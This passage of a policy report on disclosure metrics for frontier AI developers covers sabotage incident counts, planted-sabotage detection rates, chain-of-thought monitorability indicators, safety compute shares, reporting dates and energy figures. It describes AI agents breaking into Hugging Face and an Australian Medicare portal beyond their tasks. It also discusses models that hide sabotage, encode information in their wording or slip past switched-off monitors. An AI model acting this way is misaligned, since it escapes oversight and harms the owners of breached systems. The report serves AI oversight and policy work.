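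The last of the three is a count of subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to undermine the company's real research. It might sabotage an experiment, manipulate evaluation results or insert a backdoor (a hidden way into a program). The company would log the task, the model, how much autonomy the model had, how staff found out, and whether the behaviour looked deliberate or like a misunderstood instruction. It would publish the number and severity of incidents, including attempts it blocked.

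Like the invented rate of unauthorised actions in the first section, this count can rise because monitoring has improved. The problem is worse here because the system may be trying to avoid detection. Monitoring at leading companies has gaps. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

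### Reading the metrics together

Another metric on the list would help estimate how many incidents the incident count misses. A company would instruct a model to attempt sabotage in a controlled copy of its research environment and record the percentage of attempts that its oversight systems catch. If they catch 60% of these planted attempts and the company has counted 12 real ones, the true number might be about 20. This estimate assumes that real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, which may be too optimistic if a model acting on its own hides its sabotage better.

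Chan and colleagues argue that their metrics are most useful in combination because no single one perfectly matches automation or its effects. For example, they pair the survey on decisions with the retrospectives. If AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its output become more common, a company has good reason to worry. Either change alone would be hard to interpret. Such combinations work only if the figures cover the same work over the same period, since defects in product code in March would not help to interpret a survey about training runs in June.

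Even a full set of metrics could fail to show a sudden acceleration. AI might do nearly every research task while one task still done by humans, such as choosing the overall direction, limits the pace of research. Automating that last task could make progress much faster but barely change the figures. Most of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so there may be little time left to respond by the time they look alarming. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they could understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations corroborate the results or run the surveys.

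### Quarterly filings

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation that would require AI developers to report on the automation of their research every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The plan adapts the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file a quarterly report (the 10-Q) and a separate notice of major events (the 8-K). It covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The filings would be confidential.

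ARI ranks measures that an auditor can check above those that a company estimates. Its main example of an auditable measure is the share of compute devoted to autonomous work in each of four categories of research activity. Estimates such as "researcher-equivalent hours", the time that people would have needed for the same work, may only supplement it. The ranking makes sense, because an auditor can inspect computing logs but can't observe how long a person would have taken to do work that an AI did. But the auditable measure is further from what regulators want to know, because it shows how much computing was done, while the estimated hours, though flawed, are meant to measure how much research got done.

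Each filing would also report the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined. Suppose AI agents produce 100,000 outputs in a quarter and the company reports that people examined 20% of them. If three full-time reviewers did the work, with about 480 working hours each, every output they examined got a little over four minutes. That may be plenty for a corrected typing error and far too little for a change to the training code. ARI seems to have anticipated the problem, since it pairs the review share with a test of whether oversight is meaningful. The conditions are:

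- people can and do intervene before the AI's output goes into the wider research
- the volume and speed of output still let a supervisor properly assess each action
- the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- the review process gives people material control over autonomous decisions

These conditions are sensible, but somebody has to judge whether a company meets them. The blueprint also leaves much of the measurement to regulators. It names only one of the four categories, the one that covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Regulators would have to decide whether an agent that a person checks once an hour counts as autonomous, and define a material change. Without a threshold, such as a ten-point rise in the share of compute for autonomous work, each developer would decide for itself whether the four days had begun.

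Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose much of the same information, including how often people review or intervene in each type of task. They would add the ratio of compute used for AI-designed experiments to compute used for human-designed ones. But they advise against requiring these disclosures by law, and would reserve legal mandates for matters such as risk management and incident reporting. ARI argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because developers have an incentive to keep the evidence private. Google and Anthropic each chose what to count in the voluntary figures so far, which supports ARI's argument for uniformity.

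### Models at work inside the company

Charnock and colleagues ask what a developer should disclose about internal deployment. They include any model that a company uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. They reason that a model that helps build its successor poses much the same risks to the development process whether or not it is on sale.

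Most of their proposed disclosures are written answers to questions such as which uses the company prohibits and how it has tested its safeguards. One numerical item is the proportion of the company's internal AI use that runs on these privileged models, averaged over the month before publication. A company could measure use in operations, hours of chip time or tokens, and the proportion can vary widely with the unit. For example, if the privileged model needs ten times as much computing per token as the company's other models and produces 20% of the tokens, it accounts for about 71% of the computing.

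The paper contrasts internally deployed models with public ones when it explains the figure, but its definition allows a model to be both. A company that used one publicly available model for all its internal work, from emails to training code, could arguably report either 100% or zero. Counting tasks instead of models would avoid this ambiguity, but the company would then have to classify every session.

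The other important number is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline, the software and data used to build new models, that a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues include it among the four disclosures they would prioritise, and it is the only statistic of the four. The case for it is strong because an error or deliberate sabotage in the pipeline could carry over into the next model, and developers should be able to report the scale of review with little effort. The company would also have to describe its review methods, because the percentage could be the same whether experts read the code or an AI summary of it. Like ARI's review share, though, the figure counts every change equally, whether it fixes a label or alters the goals the model learns.

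They propose a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the contents, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That seems too hopeful for a number that nobody outside the company can reconstruct. But developers can give outsiders access. Charnock and colleagues point out that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

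### Whether a model's reasoning can still be monitored

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or software can read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a November report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman (2026) propose five indicators of whether such monitoring still works. They also checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed in system cards and research up to mid-October, and gave all three companies the same marks.

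| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Result for each company |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | The raw reasoning and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average legibility of the reasoning, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Scores on several tests of whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial |
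| Detection | Proportion of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system in tests | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions | Full |

Faithfulness needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. To detect this, testers add a hint that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. A model might also hide information in its exact wording, so testers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model then does worse at the task. Testers also alter the reasoning to find out whether the model relies on it at all.

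The legibility score covers only tasks that the model solves, so it leaves out whatever the model writes when it fails. Uplift can fall because monitoring has become worse or because it has improved. If a monitor catches 60% of harmful behaviour from actions alone and 80% when it also sees the reasoning, the uplift is 20 points. It drops to 5 points if less informative reasoning lowers the second figure to 65%, or if better tools raise the first to 75%. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report the results under each condition as well as the uplift.

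A monitor with a good detection score also catches nothing while it is switched off. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Their framework excludes how much activity a monitor covers, so a developer could report all five indicators without revealing such a gap.

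They conclude from their audit that companies could feasibly report the full set, since for each indicator at least one developer has already disclosed something. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because on four of the five indicators no company got more than a partial mark. A partial mark typically means that the company tested only one area, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or summarised the data instead of publishing it. The selection method also favoured indicators that companies already publish. The original authors scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including how realistic it was that developers would adopt the disclosure, and counted existing disclosure by some developers in a candidate's favour.

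A full mark doesn't make a figure standard in the sense of the first section, either. All three companies report uplift, but they use different tasks, conditions and metrics, which limits comparison. Davies and Bearman leave the choice of test to developers so that companies can use the best methods available and have less opportunity to train towards a fixed test. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, instead fix the test for one of the figures in their proposed "nutrition labels" for AI systems. Developers would have to measure energy use under a standard setting that specifies the task, hardware and measurement protocol. That works for energy because an AI system has little to gain from behaving differently when its electricity is metered. A fixed test of misbehaviour is riskier because a model might learn to recognise it.

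At least one company has published an unfavourable result. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models. The disclosure drew considerable scrutiny, but OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability.

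## What would the share of resources spent on safety reveal?

A safety share is the proportion of a developer's resources, such as computing power, money or staff time, that goes to making AI safe. In October 2026, State Senator Josh Becker, a California Democrat, announced the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major AI developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI*. The article's text describes the bill as already introduced, but its headline describes it as planned. The headline is probably right, since legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

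KALW's account gives no percentage and doesn't specify whether "research" means money, computing power, staff or projects. It also doesn't define safety, the reporting period, or which developers count as major. It doesn't name a verifier, but two laws California recently passed could help to supply one. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, as Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) explains.

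### One company, four safety shares

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a year. It uses 4 for alignment research, which studies how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Another 6 go to safety tests, 8 to safety training for its products and 2 to monitoring. The remaining 80 go to other experiments (30), the final training run of a new model (20) and serving customers (30).

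| Counted as safety | Divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| All four safety items (20) | All compute (100) | 20% |
| All four safety items (20) | Everything except serving customers (70) | about 29% |
| All four safety items (20) | Everything except serving customers and the final run (50) | 40% |

The highest share is ten times the lowest, and each can be reasonably defended. Safety spending could include only alignment research, the item with the least obvious commercial use, but tests and monitoring protect people too, so it would be odd to leave them out. The total could exclude serving customers, because that isn't research, and the final training run, because it mostly applies what earlier experiments found.

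Becker's reported wording, a percentage of research, might not match any of the four. If research means alignment work plus the other experiments, the share is 4 out of 34, or about 12%. If safety tests also count as research, it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. This company would therefore break a legal minimum of 10% under the first row of the table but meet it under both of these readings.

The denominator also affects how the share changes over time. If customer demand doubles and the company adds 30 units to meet it, the 20% share falls to about 15% even though the company has not cut safety work. The 29% share stays the same because its denominator excludes the resources used to serve customers.

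### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The denominator was therefore the computing power OpenAI had obtained by the middle of 2023. Suppose this came to 100 units a year and the company's capacity then tripled annually. OpenAI would have kept its promise in full by giving the team a steady 20 units a year, but the team's share of the company's compute would have fallen from 20% in the first year to about 7% in the second, 2% in the third and less than 1% in the fourth. The wording also didn't specify whether the team would get its compute evenly or mostly at the end.

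OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI had published no regular figures that anyone could use to check this.

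In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as what OpenAI had said the year before, but it covers much more work than one team's research on superintelligence. The invented developer above, with 4 units of alignment research, would fall far short of a 20% pledge for alignment but would exactly meet one for safety across the company.

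### What happens when spending earns a reward

Altman's restatement concerned a voluntary promise, but companies have a stronger reason to broaden what they count when a law rewards them for reaching a spending threshold. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) provides the best evidence of how much they do this.

China taxed the profits of approved high-technology companies at 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research. From 2008, the minimum was 3% for large companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 6% for small ones. A company just below its threshold could therefore save a lot of tax by reporting slightly more research spending.

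The economists found in administrative tax records that unusually many companies reported research spending just above their threshold and unusually few just below it. Other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point, which suggests that some companies had relabelled ordinary office costs as research rather than doing more research. The economists fitted a model of companies' decisions to these patterns and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

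The policy also increased genuine research, so the study doesn't show that spending thresholds are useless. The 24.2% figure may not carry over to AI safety. Relabelling could be easier for AI developers because "safety" has no established accounting definition, whereas research spending does. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a regulator could examine each one far more closely than Chinese officials could examine thousands of manufacturers.

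A developer could raise its reported alignment share by relabelling work it already does. Suppose 5 of the 30 units for other experiments went on making a model follow instructions more reliably. The company could plausibly call this alignment research, because a model that ignores instructions is a safety problem. Its alignment share would rise from 4% to 9% without any change in the work.

A second proposal in California could strengthen this incentive. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency published non-binding recommendations under which companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could also cap this use. Wiblin warns in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the law would have to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabelling their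 work. If the cap exempted safety research and Becker's bill set a minimum for it, a developer could move towards compliance with both rules by calling the same automated experiment safety work. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Governor Gavin Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office, so the details may come soon.

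### What an auditor could check

The main argument for publishing the share spent on safety is that computing power is scarce. A company could have used the computing power it devotes to alignment research for a new product or a paying customer, so the split shows how much it was willing to give up for safety. Executives can call safety their first priority without committing any resources to it. If they also have to publish a figure of, say, 4%, employees, investors and legislators can ask why it isn't higher and check next year whether it has changed.

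An auditor could check this figure because developers already track their computing closely. The auditor could compare the reported total with usage logs and with electricity and cloud bills, then confirm that the categories add up to that total. If the developer has audited financial statements, the auditor could also compare its computing costs with those. These checks would make it hard for a developer to report safety compute that it never used.

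The company would find it much easier to misclassify 10 units that it did use. The logs may show that a job occupied 1,000 chips for a week, but the accounts won't show whether the experiment was about safety. To judge that, the auditor has to understand the experiment and be willing to contradict the company's description of it. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. According to CalMatters, Newsom's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. That would be especially useful for a safety share, because the figure depends heavily on judgements about categories.

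### Spending is not safety

A safety share measures an input, and more input doesn't always mean less risk. If engineers find a way to run the same safety tests equally well with half the compute, the invented company's 6 units for tests fall to 3 and its safety share of total compute drops from 20% to about 18%. A company might also spend more on safety training because its model behaves badly, so a high share could be a sign of trouble. Company size matters too, since a company that spends 4% of 100 units on alignment research puts twice as much compute into it as one that spends 20% of 10.

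Much safety work also improves products. Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or an agent that deletes their files, so a developer with no interest in catastrophic risk would still run some of the 8 units of safety training and the 2 units of monitoring. Some alignment research has improved products too. Safety researchers helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and it later made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. It would have been hard to say in advance whether the compute used for that research belonged under safety or product development.

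This overlap matters for policies that reserve compute for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Gan tested simple rules that hold these shares constant. Under these rules, committing compute to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability.

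Gan's model also shows that a company's safety share can rise without the company slowing down. Suppose the invented developer raises alignment research from 4 units to 10. Alignment would be 10% of total compute whether the extra 6 units came from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking them from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking them from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

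In the baseline case of Gan's model, taking compute from customers and spending it on safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. But the model assumes that safety research builds knowledge that reduces risk, and a company's spending figure can't show whether the company's own research does.

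### A definition that could survive both sides

The most defensible headline figure would cover only safety research. A job would count if the company had recorded, before running it, that its main purpose was to prevent severe harm or loss of control. The company would also have to publish the results or, if they were too sensitive, show them to the verifier. Gan notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum compute share for "transparent safety research". Openness makes it harder to relabel other work as safety research, because outside researchers can judge whether a project had anything to do with safety.

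The denominator would be all compute used over the year except what went to serving customers, so that growth in sales would not change the share. It should include the final training run, because otherwise a company could raise its share by reclassifying experiments as part of that run. If the invented developer did this with 10 units of experiments, the 40% in the table would become 50%. Under the narrower definition, its headline share is 4 out of 70, or about 6%, as long as the alignment research meets both conditions.

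The company would publish the rest of the split next to that figure, in absolute amounts as well as percentages, with separate lines for tests, safety training and monitoring. Readers who think these belong under safety could add them back and calculate any of the four shares in the table. Mixed-purpose work would get its own line, so that a disputed project couldn't inflate the headline figure. Exact amounts might have to go only to the regulator, to keep the details from competitors.

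It is harder to decide whether to set a minimum share. The Chinese evidence suggests that a minimum might increase both real safety research and relabelling. But if the law required 10% and every developer reported between 10% and 11%, readers would learn little about which company cared most about safety. Publishing the split without a minimum would preserve more of that information, but it would do less to achieve what appears to be Becker's aim of making reluctant companies spend more.

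Even the narrow figure should be called "compute used for safety research", because readers may mistake a "safety share" for a measure of how safe the company is. The figure would be more informative alongside a result, such as the percentage of planted sabotage attempts that the company's monitoring catches. If the share rose from 6% to 12% over two years while the detection rate stayed at 60%, the board would have good reason to ask what the extra research had achieved.

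## How much does the date of measurement change the figure?

A company can double or halve the safety share it reports by choosing when to measure it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the share of the company's computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". At the time, OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated chips to search its records for break-ins by its own agents, and it is unclear whether the percentage includes that work.

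Suppose a developer spends 4% of its compute on alignment from January to September and 12% from October to December. A measurement on 31 December gives 12%, while the average for the year is 6%.

### Snapshot, average, peak and trigger

A rule can fix the timing of a figure in four ways. It can require the company to measure the figure on a set day (a snapshot), average it over the reporting period, report its highest value in the period (the peak), or report whenever it changes by more than a set amount (a trigger).

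A hypothetical developer lets AI agents change its training code without a person approving each change. It runs 2,000 of these agents at a time on 89 days of a 90-day quarter, and 50,000 on the other day, in a rush before a launch. The right-hand column shows what happens if the company also pauses every agent on the last day of the quarter.

| Rule | Ordinary quarter | With a pause on the last day |
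|---|---|---|
| Snapshot on the last day | 2,000 | 0 |
| Daily average | 2,533 | 2,511 |
| Peak | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Trigger at 10,000 agents | Report after the rush | Report after the rush |

Snapshots work best for quantities that exist at a given moment and are slow or expensive to change, such as staff or installed computing capacity. The gender pay gap rules can rely on a single date, 5 April, because an employer can't easily rearrange its senior staff for a week. A developer can move computing power between jobs within minutes, so a figure for how it uses that power needs to be an average over time. For models in internal use, a list with start and end dates would be better than a snapshot or an average, since "an average of 2.4 models" means very little.

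Developers need to report events, such as break-ins or sabotage attempts, as a total for the period. A snapshot would show zero on most days, and an average only restates the total (30 incidents in a quarter is about a third of an incident a day).

The peak is useful where one bad day could do lasting damage, as with the 50,000 agents. But if the rule counts by the minute instead of by the day, a ten-minute test could set the peak for the whole quarter. A company that reaches a high peak in the first week also has no reason to stay below it for the other twelve weeks.

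Charnock and colleagues think a fixed schedule is probably easier to enforce and verify, while a trigger could be more informative but depends on developers to monitor themselves, so they combine a trigger with a 90-day limit. As one option, they discuss defining a significant change as anything that invalidates the developer's last safety case, its written argument that the system is safe enough to use. This definition is sensible, but a developer has to re-examine its own argument to know whether it has failed. An outsider with access to the logs could check a numerical trigger much more easily.

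The share of internal AI use that runs on privileged models is a one-month average, so a company that publishes every 90 days would leave about two months out of three unmeasured. The company can also publish early, which gives it some choice over which month counts.

### How banks shrank at the end of the quarter

Banks provide the best-known example of a company changing its figures for a snapshot date. A bank's leverage ratio compares its assets with its own capital, and a high ratio means that a small loss on the assets could wipe the capital out. From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed the American investment bank Lehman Brothers to reduce its ratio, which it published every quarter. Lehman couldn't sell many of its property investments without heavy losses, so it relied increasingly on a transaction it called Repo 105:

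1. Shortly before the quarter ended, Lehman handed securities to another firm in return for cash and agreed to take them back, usually seven to ten days later. An agreement like this is a repurchase agreement, or repo, and is in substance a secured loan.
2. Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, more than in an ordinary repo. On the strength of that extra margin it recorded the transaction as a sale. The securities left its balance sheet, cash took their place and no new debt appeared.
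3. It used the cash to pay off other debts, which reduced both its assets and its liabilities, and therefore its leverage ratio.
4. A few days into the new quarter it borrowed money, repaid the cash with interest and took the securities back.

Lehman had $40.0 billion of securities off its balance sheet in this way on 28 February 2008, $49.1 billion the next day, when its first quarter ended, and $12.75 billion by 14 March. On 30 May, the end of the second quarter, it had $50.4 billion. Lehman reported a net leverage ratio (which leaves out some safer assets) of 12.1 for that quarter. The ratio would have been 13.9 if Lehman had used ordinary repos. Under Lehman's own rules, a change of 0.1 in the ratio was enough to reopen a closed balance sheet.

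Lehman never told investors about these transactions, which cost it more than ordinary repos. Martin Kelly, its global financial controller, later said that "there was no substance to the transactions". The bank had an internal guideline that the month-end total should not exceed 120% of the daily average, but broke it at every quarter-end after early 2006. Outsiders could have applied the same test if Lehman had published both numbers.

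An averaging rule would have corrected only part of the distortion, because Lehman used Repo 105 all the time and used more of it at quarter-ends. On 30 April 2008, in the middle of the quarter, the total was still about $24.7 billion. If the total had been the same on 30 May, the reported ratio would have been about 13.0, roughly halfway to the true one. The rest of the distortion came from a definition that let a loan count as a sale, which averaging would not have changed.

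Other banks also shrank at quarter-ends, by legal means. In a 2015 working paper for the US Office of Financial Research, the economist Benjamin Munyan found that non-American banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one large part of the American repo market at each quarter-end, about a tenth of that market. He linked the pattern to European banks, which reported their leverage as of the last day of the quarter, while American banks reported averages. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, responded in 2019 by requiring large banks to disclose their leverage ratio both at quarter-end and with repos and similar transactions measured as a daily average, so that readers can compare the two.

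An AI developer could lower its figure on the snapshot date more cheaply than Lehman did, since pausing agents for a day loses only a day's work. For anything that computers log continuously, a regulator could prevent this by choosing the date at random after the quarter has ended and having the company look up the value in its records. A random date would be much harder to game than a known one such as 30 June, but this works only if the records are complete, and a single random day would miss the rush in the invented example 89 times out of 90.

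### How quickly a figure goes out of date

An honest snapshot can also mislead if the quantity grows fast. Anthropic's index of research that Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If it started at exactly 1% and grew at a constant rate, the time it took to double was

$$\frac{6}{\log_2 26} \approx 1.3 \text{ months}$$

The monthly values would have been roughly 1%, 1.7%, 3%, 5%, 9%, 15% and 26%. Under a rule requiring one snapshot each February, the latest official figure would have stayed at 1% through the following January. With quarterly snapshots, the true share just before each new measurement would be about five times the last measured one, and with monthly snapshots it would be 1.7 times. Any delay between measuring and publishing adds to the gap.

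Averaging helps against manipulation but makes this problem worse. The average share over the six months would be about 8%, which the actual share passed around the start of June. A company could avoid the trade-off by listing three monthly averages in its quarterly report instead of a single figure.

The timing of reports also depends on what triggers them. A rule that required a report after every ten-point rise would have produced none until late June, when the share reached 11%. A rule that required one after every doubling would have produced the first in late March, at 2%, and another every five or six weeks. The doubling rule gives earlier warning but risks false alarms, because a change from 1% to 2% may only reflect a difference in how somebody rated a few tasks.

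Real growth is less regular than this. At the same rate, the share would have passed 100% around the end of October, which is impossible, so the rate has to fall at some point. Two measurements can't show whether it already has, which is another reason to publish more.

### When the company finds out late

For events, the hardest timing question is how to treat those a company discovers after filing its report. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI didn't notice at the time. After its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July, it searched billions of earlier runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed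 an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff there found the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the incident and another four to tell the agency. A second-quarter report filed in July would have omitted it, though whoever prepared the report could have believed it was complete. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

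A company can count an incident in the quarter it happened or the quarter the company found it. If OpenAI counts by when incidents happened, the Medicare incident belongs to the second quarter, and OpenAI would have to restate a figure it had already filed. If it counts by when it found them, the incident belongs to the third quarter and the earlier figure stands.

The date of measurement changes the figure a lot when a developer finds many old incidents at once. Suppose a developer's agents cause 40 incidents every quarter, and the developer notices 10 of them in each of the first two quarters. In the third quarter, it installs better monitoring and notices 30 of that quarter's incidents. It also reviews old records and finds another 25 from each of the earlier quarters.

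| Incidents | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| By date of discovery | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| By date of occurrence, as first filed | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| By date of occurrence, restated | 35 | 35 | 30 |

When incidents are counted by date of discovery, the total rises eightfold in the quarter when the company searches hardest, so searching makes the company look worse. The restated figures are the most accurate, but they appear to show a small improvement that never happened, because the company has had less time to find the latest incidents. Insurers have the same problem with claims that arrive years after an accident. They tabulate how the known total for each accident year has grown over time, and use the pattern to estimate how many claims are still to come. Developers could publish a similar table for incidents, though a change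 in monitoring would disturb the pattern.

OpenAI would regularly have to restate its figures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so figures for at least three quarters could change. Such corrections are optional under the state laws. ARI would protect a developer that finds and corrects its own filing errors in good faith. This is sensible because fear of a penalty would otherwise discourage corrections.

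An incident's severity rating can change along with the count. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its later public account, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. A company that had classified the incident using the facts in the email might have had to move it to a higher category within weeks.

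The date of an incident and the date of its discovery both need definitions. The break-in happened between about four and five in the morning on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. An incident at the same hour on 1 July would fall in the third quarter in Canberra and the second in San Francisco, so a rule has to specify a time zone. The date of discovery is easier to manipulate. Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and a company could use the same reasoning to delay recording a discovery. It would be safer to define discovery as the moment an employee or a monitoring system first records a suspicion.

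The start date of a reporting deadline can be ambiguous in the same way. In the text of ARI's blueprint, developers have four business days to report a material change after discovering it, but in the summary table the four days start at the change itself. A developer that discovered a change two months after it happened and reported it the next day would be on time according to the text but almost two months late according to the table.

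The most useful remedy would be for companies to publish when each incident happened, when they discovered it and when they told those affected. Readers could then count incidents by any of these dates and see whether the delays were getting shorter. There is some evidence that delays can be reduced. OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring to its training tests, and according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*, this allowed it to alert the government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. If companies found most incidents that fast, counting by date of occurrence or date of discovery would give nearly the same totals.

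### Which version of the model?

The measurement date also determines which version of a model a figure describes, because developers keep changing their models. A company may test one version for a system card and release another a few weeks later that has had further training or additional safeguards. Its staff may meanwhile use a third version that customers never see.

The model that broke into the Medicare portal was of that third kind. OpenAI described it as experimental, internal-only and not intended for public release, and it ran without all the safeguards in the company's public products. An incident rate for released models would have correctly excluded it, as would the test results in a system card.

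Suppose a developer tests a model on 1 March and its monitoring catches 90% of planted sabotage attempts. On 1 April it releases a version with extra filters, for which the rate is 92%. Since mid-March, its own researchers have been using a more capable version with fewer restrictions, for which the rate is 60%. The system card gives 90%, but by April nobody uses the version it describes. Customers have a slightly safer model than the one tested, while the company's most sensitive work depends on a much riskier one.

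Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer regular reports on internal use to a section in each system card, because a card can miss work unrelated to the model it covers, such as the evaluation of other models. A card can also come late. Anthropic's staff, for example, were already using Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. ARI applies the same obligations to internal and public use for a similar reason, citing evidence that models can reach dangerous thresholds inside a company before the public has access to them.

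A company should publish each standard figure with the exact model version, the date of the test and the safeguards that were active. For capabilities, it should report the result for the most capable version that anyone used during the period, since an average over several versions would describe none of them. For incidents, it should record which version was responsible.

Internal models may change continuously through additional training, and no company can run every test on every version. Charnock and colleagues suggest benchmark scores for each major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Someone would still have to define a major update. The definition could use a fixed amount of additional training compute since the last full test, which an auditor could check in the logs. It could also include a quick capability test to catch improvements that need little compute.

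## Can figures be compared when companies count and average differently?

Suppose an AI company handles ten requests. Nine are chat prompts that use 0.2 watt-hours of electricity each, and the tenth is an agent task that uses 50. The *median*, the middle value when requests are ranked by electricity use, is 0.2 watt-hours. The *mean*, the total divided by the number of requests, is 5.18 watt-hours, about 26 times as much.

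A *weighted average* combines the averages of several groups and gives each group a chosen weight. If the weights are the groups' shares of all requests, the result is the same as the mean:

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 50 = 5.18$$

If the company gives chat and agents equal weight because they are two separate products, the weighted average is 25.1.

The median is the best guide to what a typical request uses but a poor guide to the total. Ten requests at the median would use 2 watt-hours, less than 4% of the 51.8 these ten used. Two companies with identical customers could therefore appear to differ 26-fold just because one published a median and the other a mean. If the agent task grew to 500 watt-hours, the mean would rise from 5.18 to 50.18, while the median would stay at 0.2.

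### Google's median prompt

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of energy in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). Of this, 0.14 went to the AI chips, 0.06 to the ordinary processors and memory that support them, 0.02 to machines kept idle in case demand rises, and 0.02 to cooling and other overheads. Crownhart (2025), in *In a first, Google has released data*, called the estimate the most transparent yet from a big AI company.

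Google also calculated the figure by a narrower method, closer to that of earlier studies, and got 0.10. The narrower method covers only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Both methods leave out the energy for training the model, the outside network that carries the prompt, and the user's own device.

Google calculates its median from the averages of its models rather than from individual prompts. It calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. For the ten requests above, this method gives 0.2 if a small model handles the chats and a larger one handles the agent task, but 5.18, which is the mean, if a single model handles all ten.

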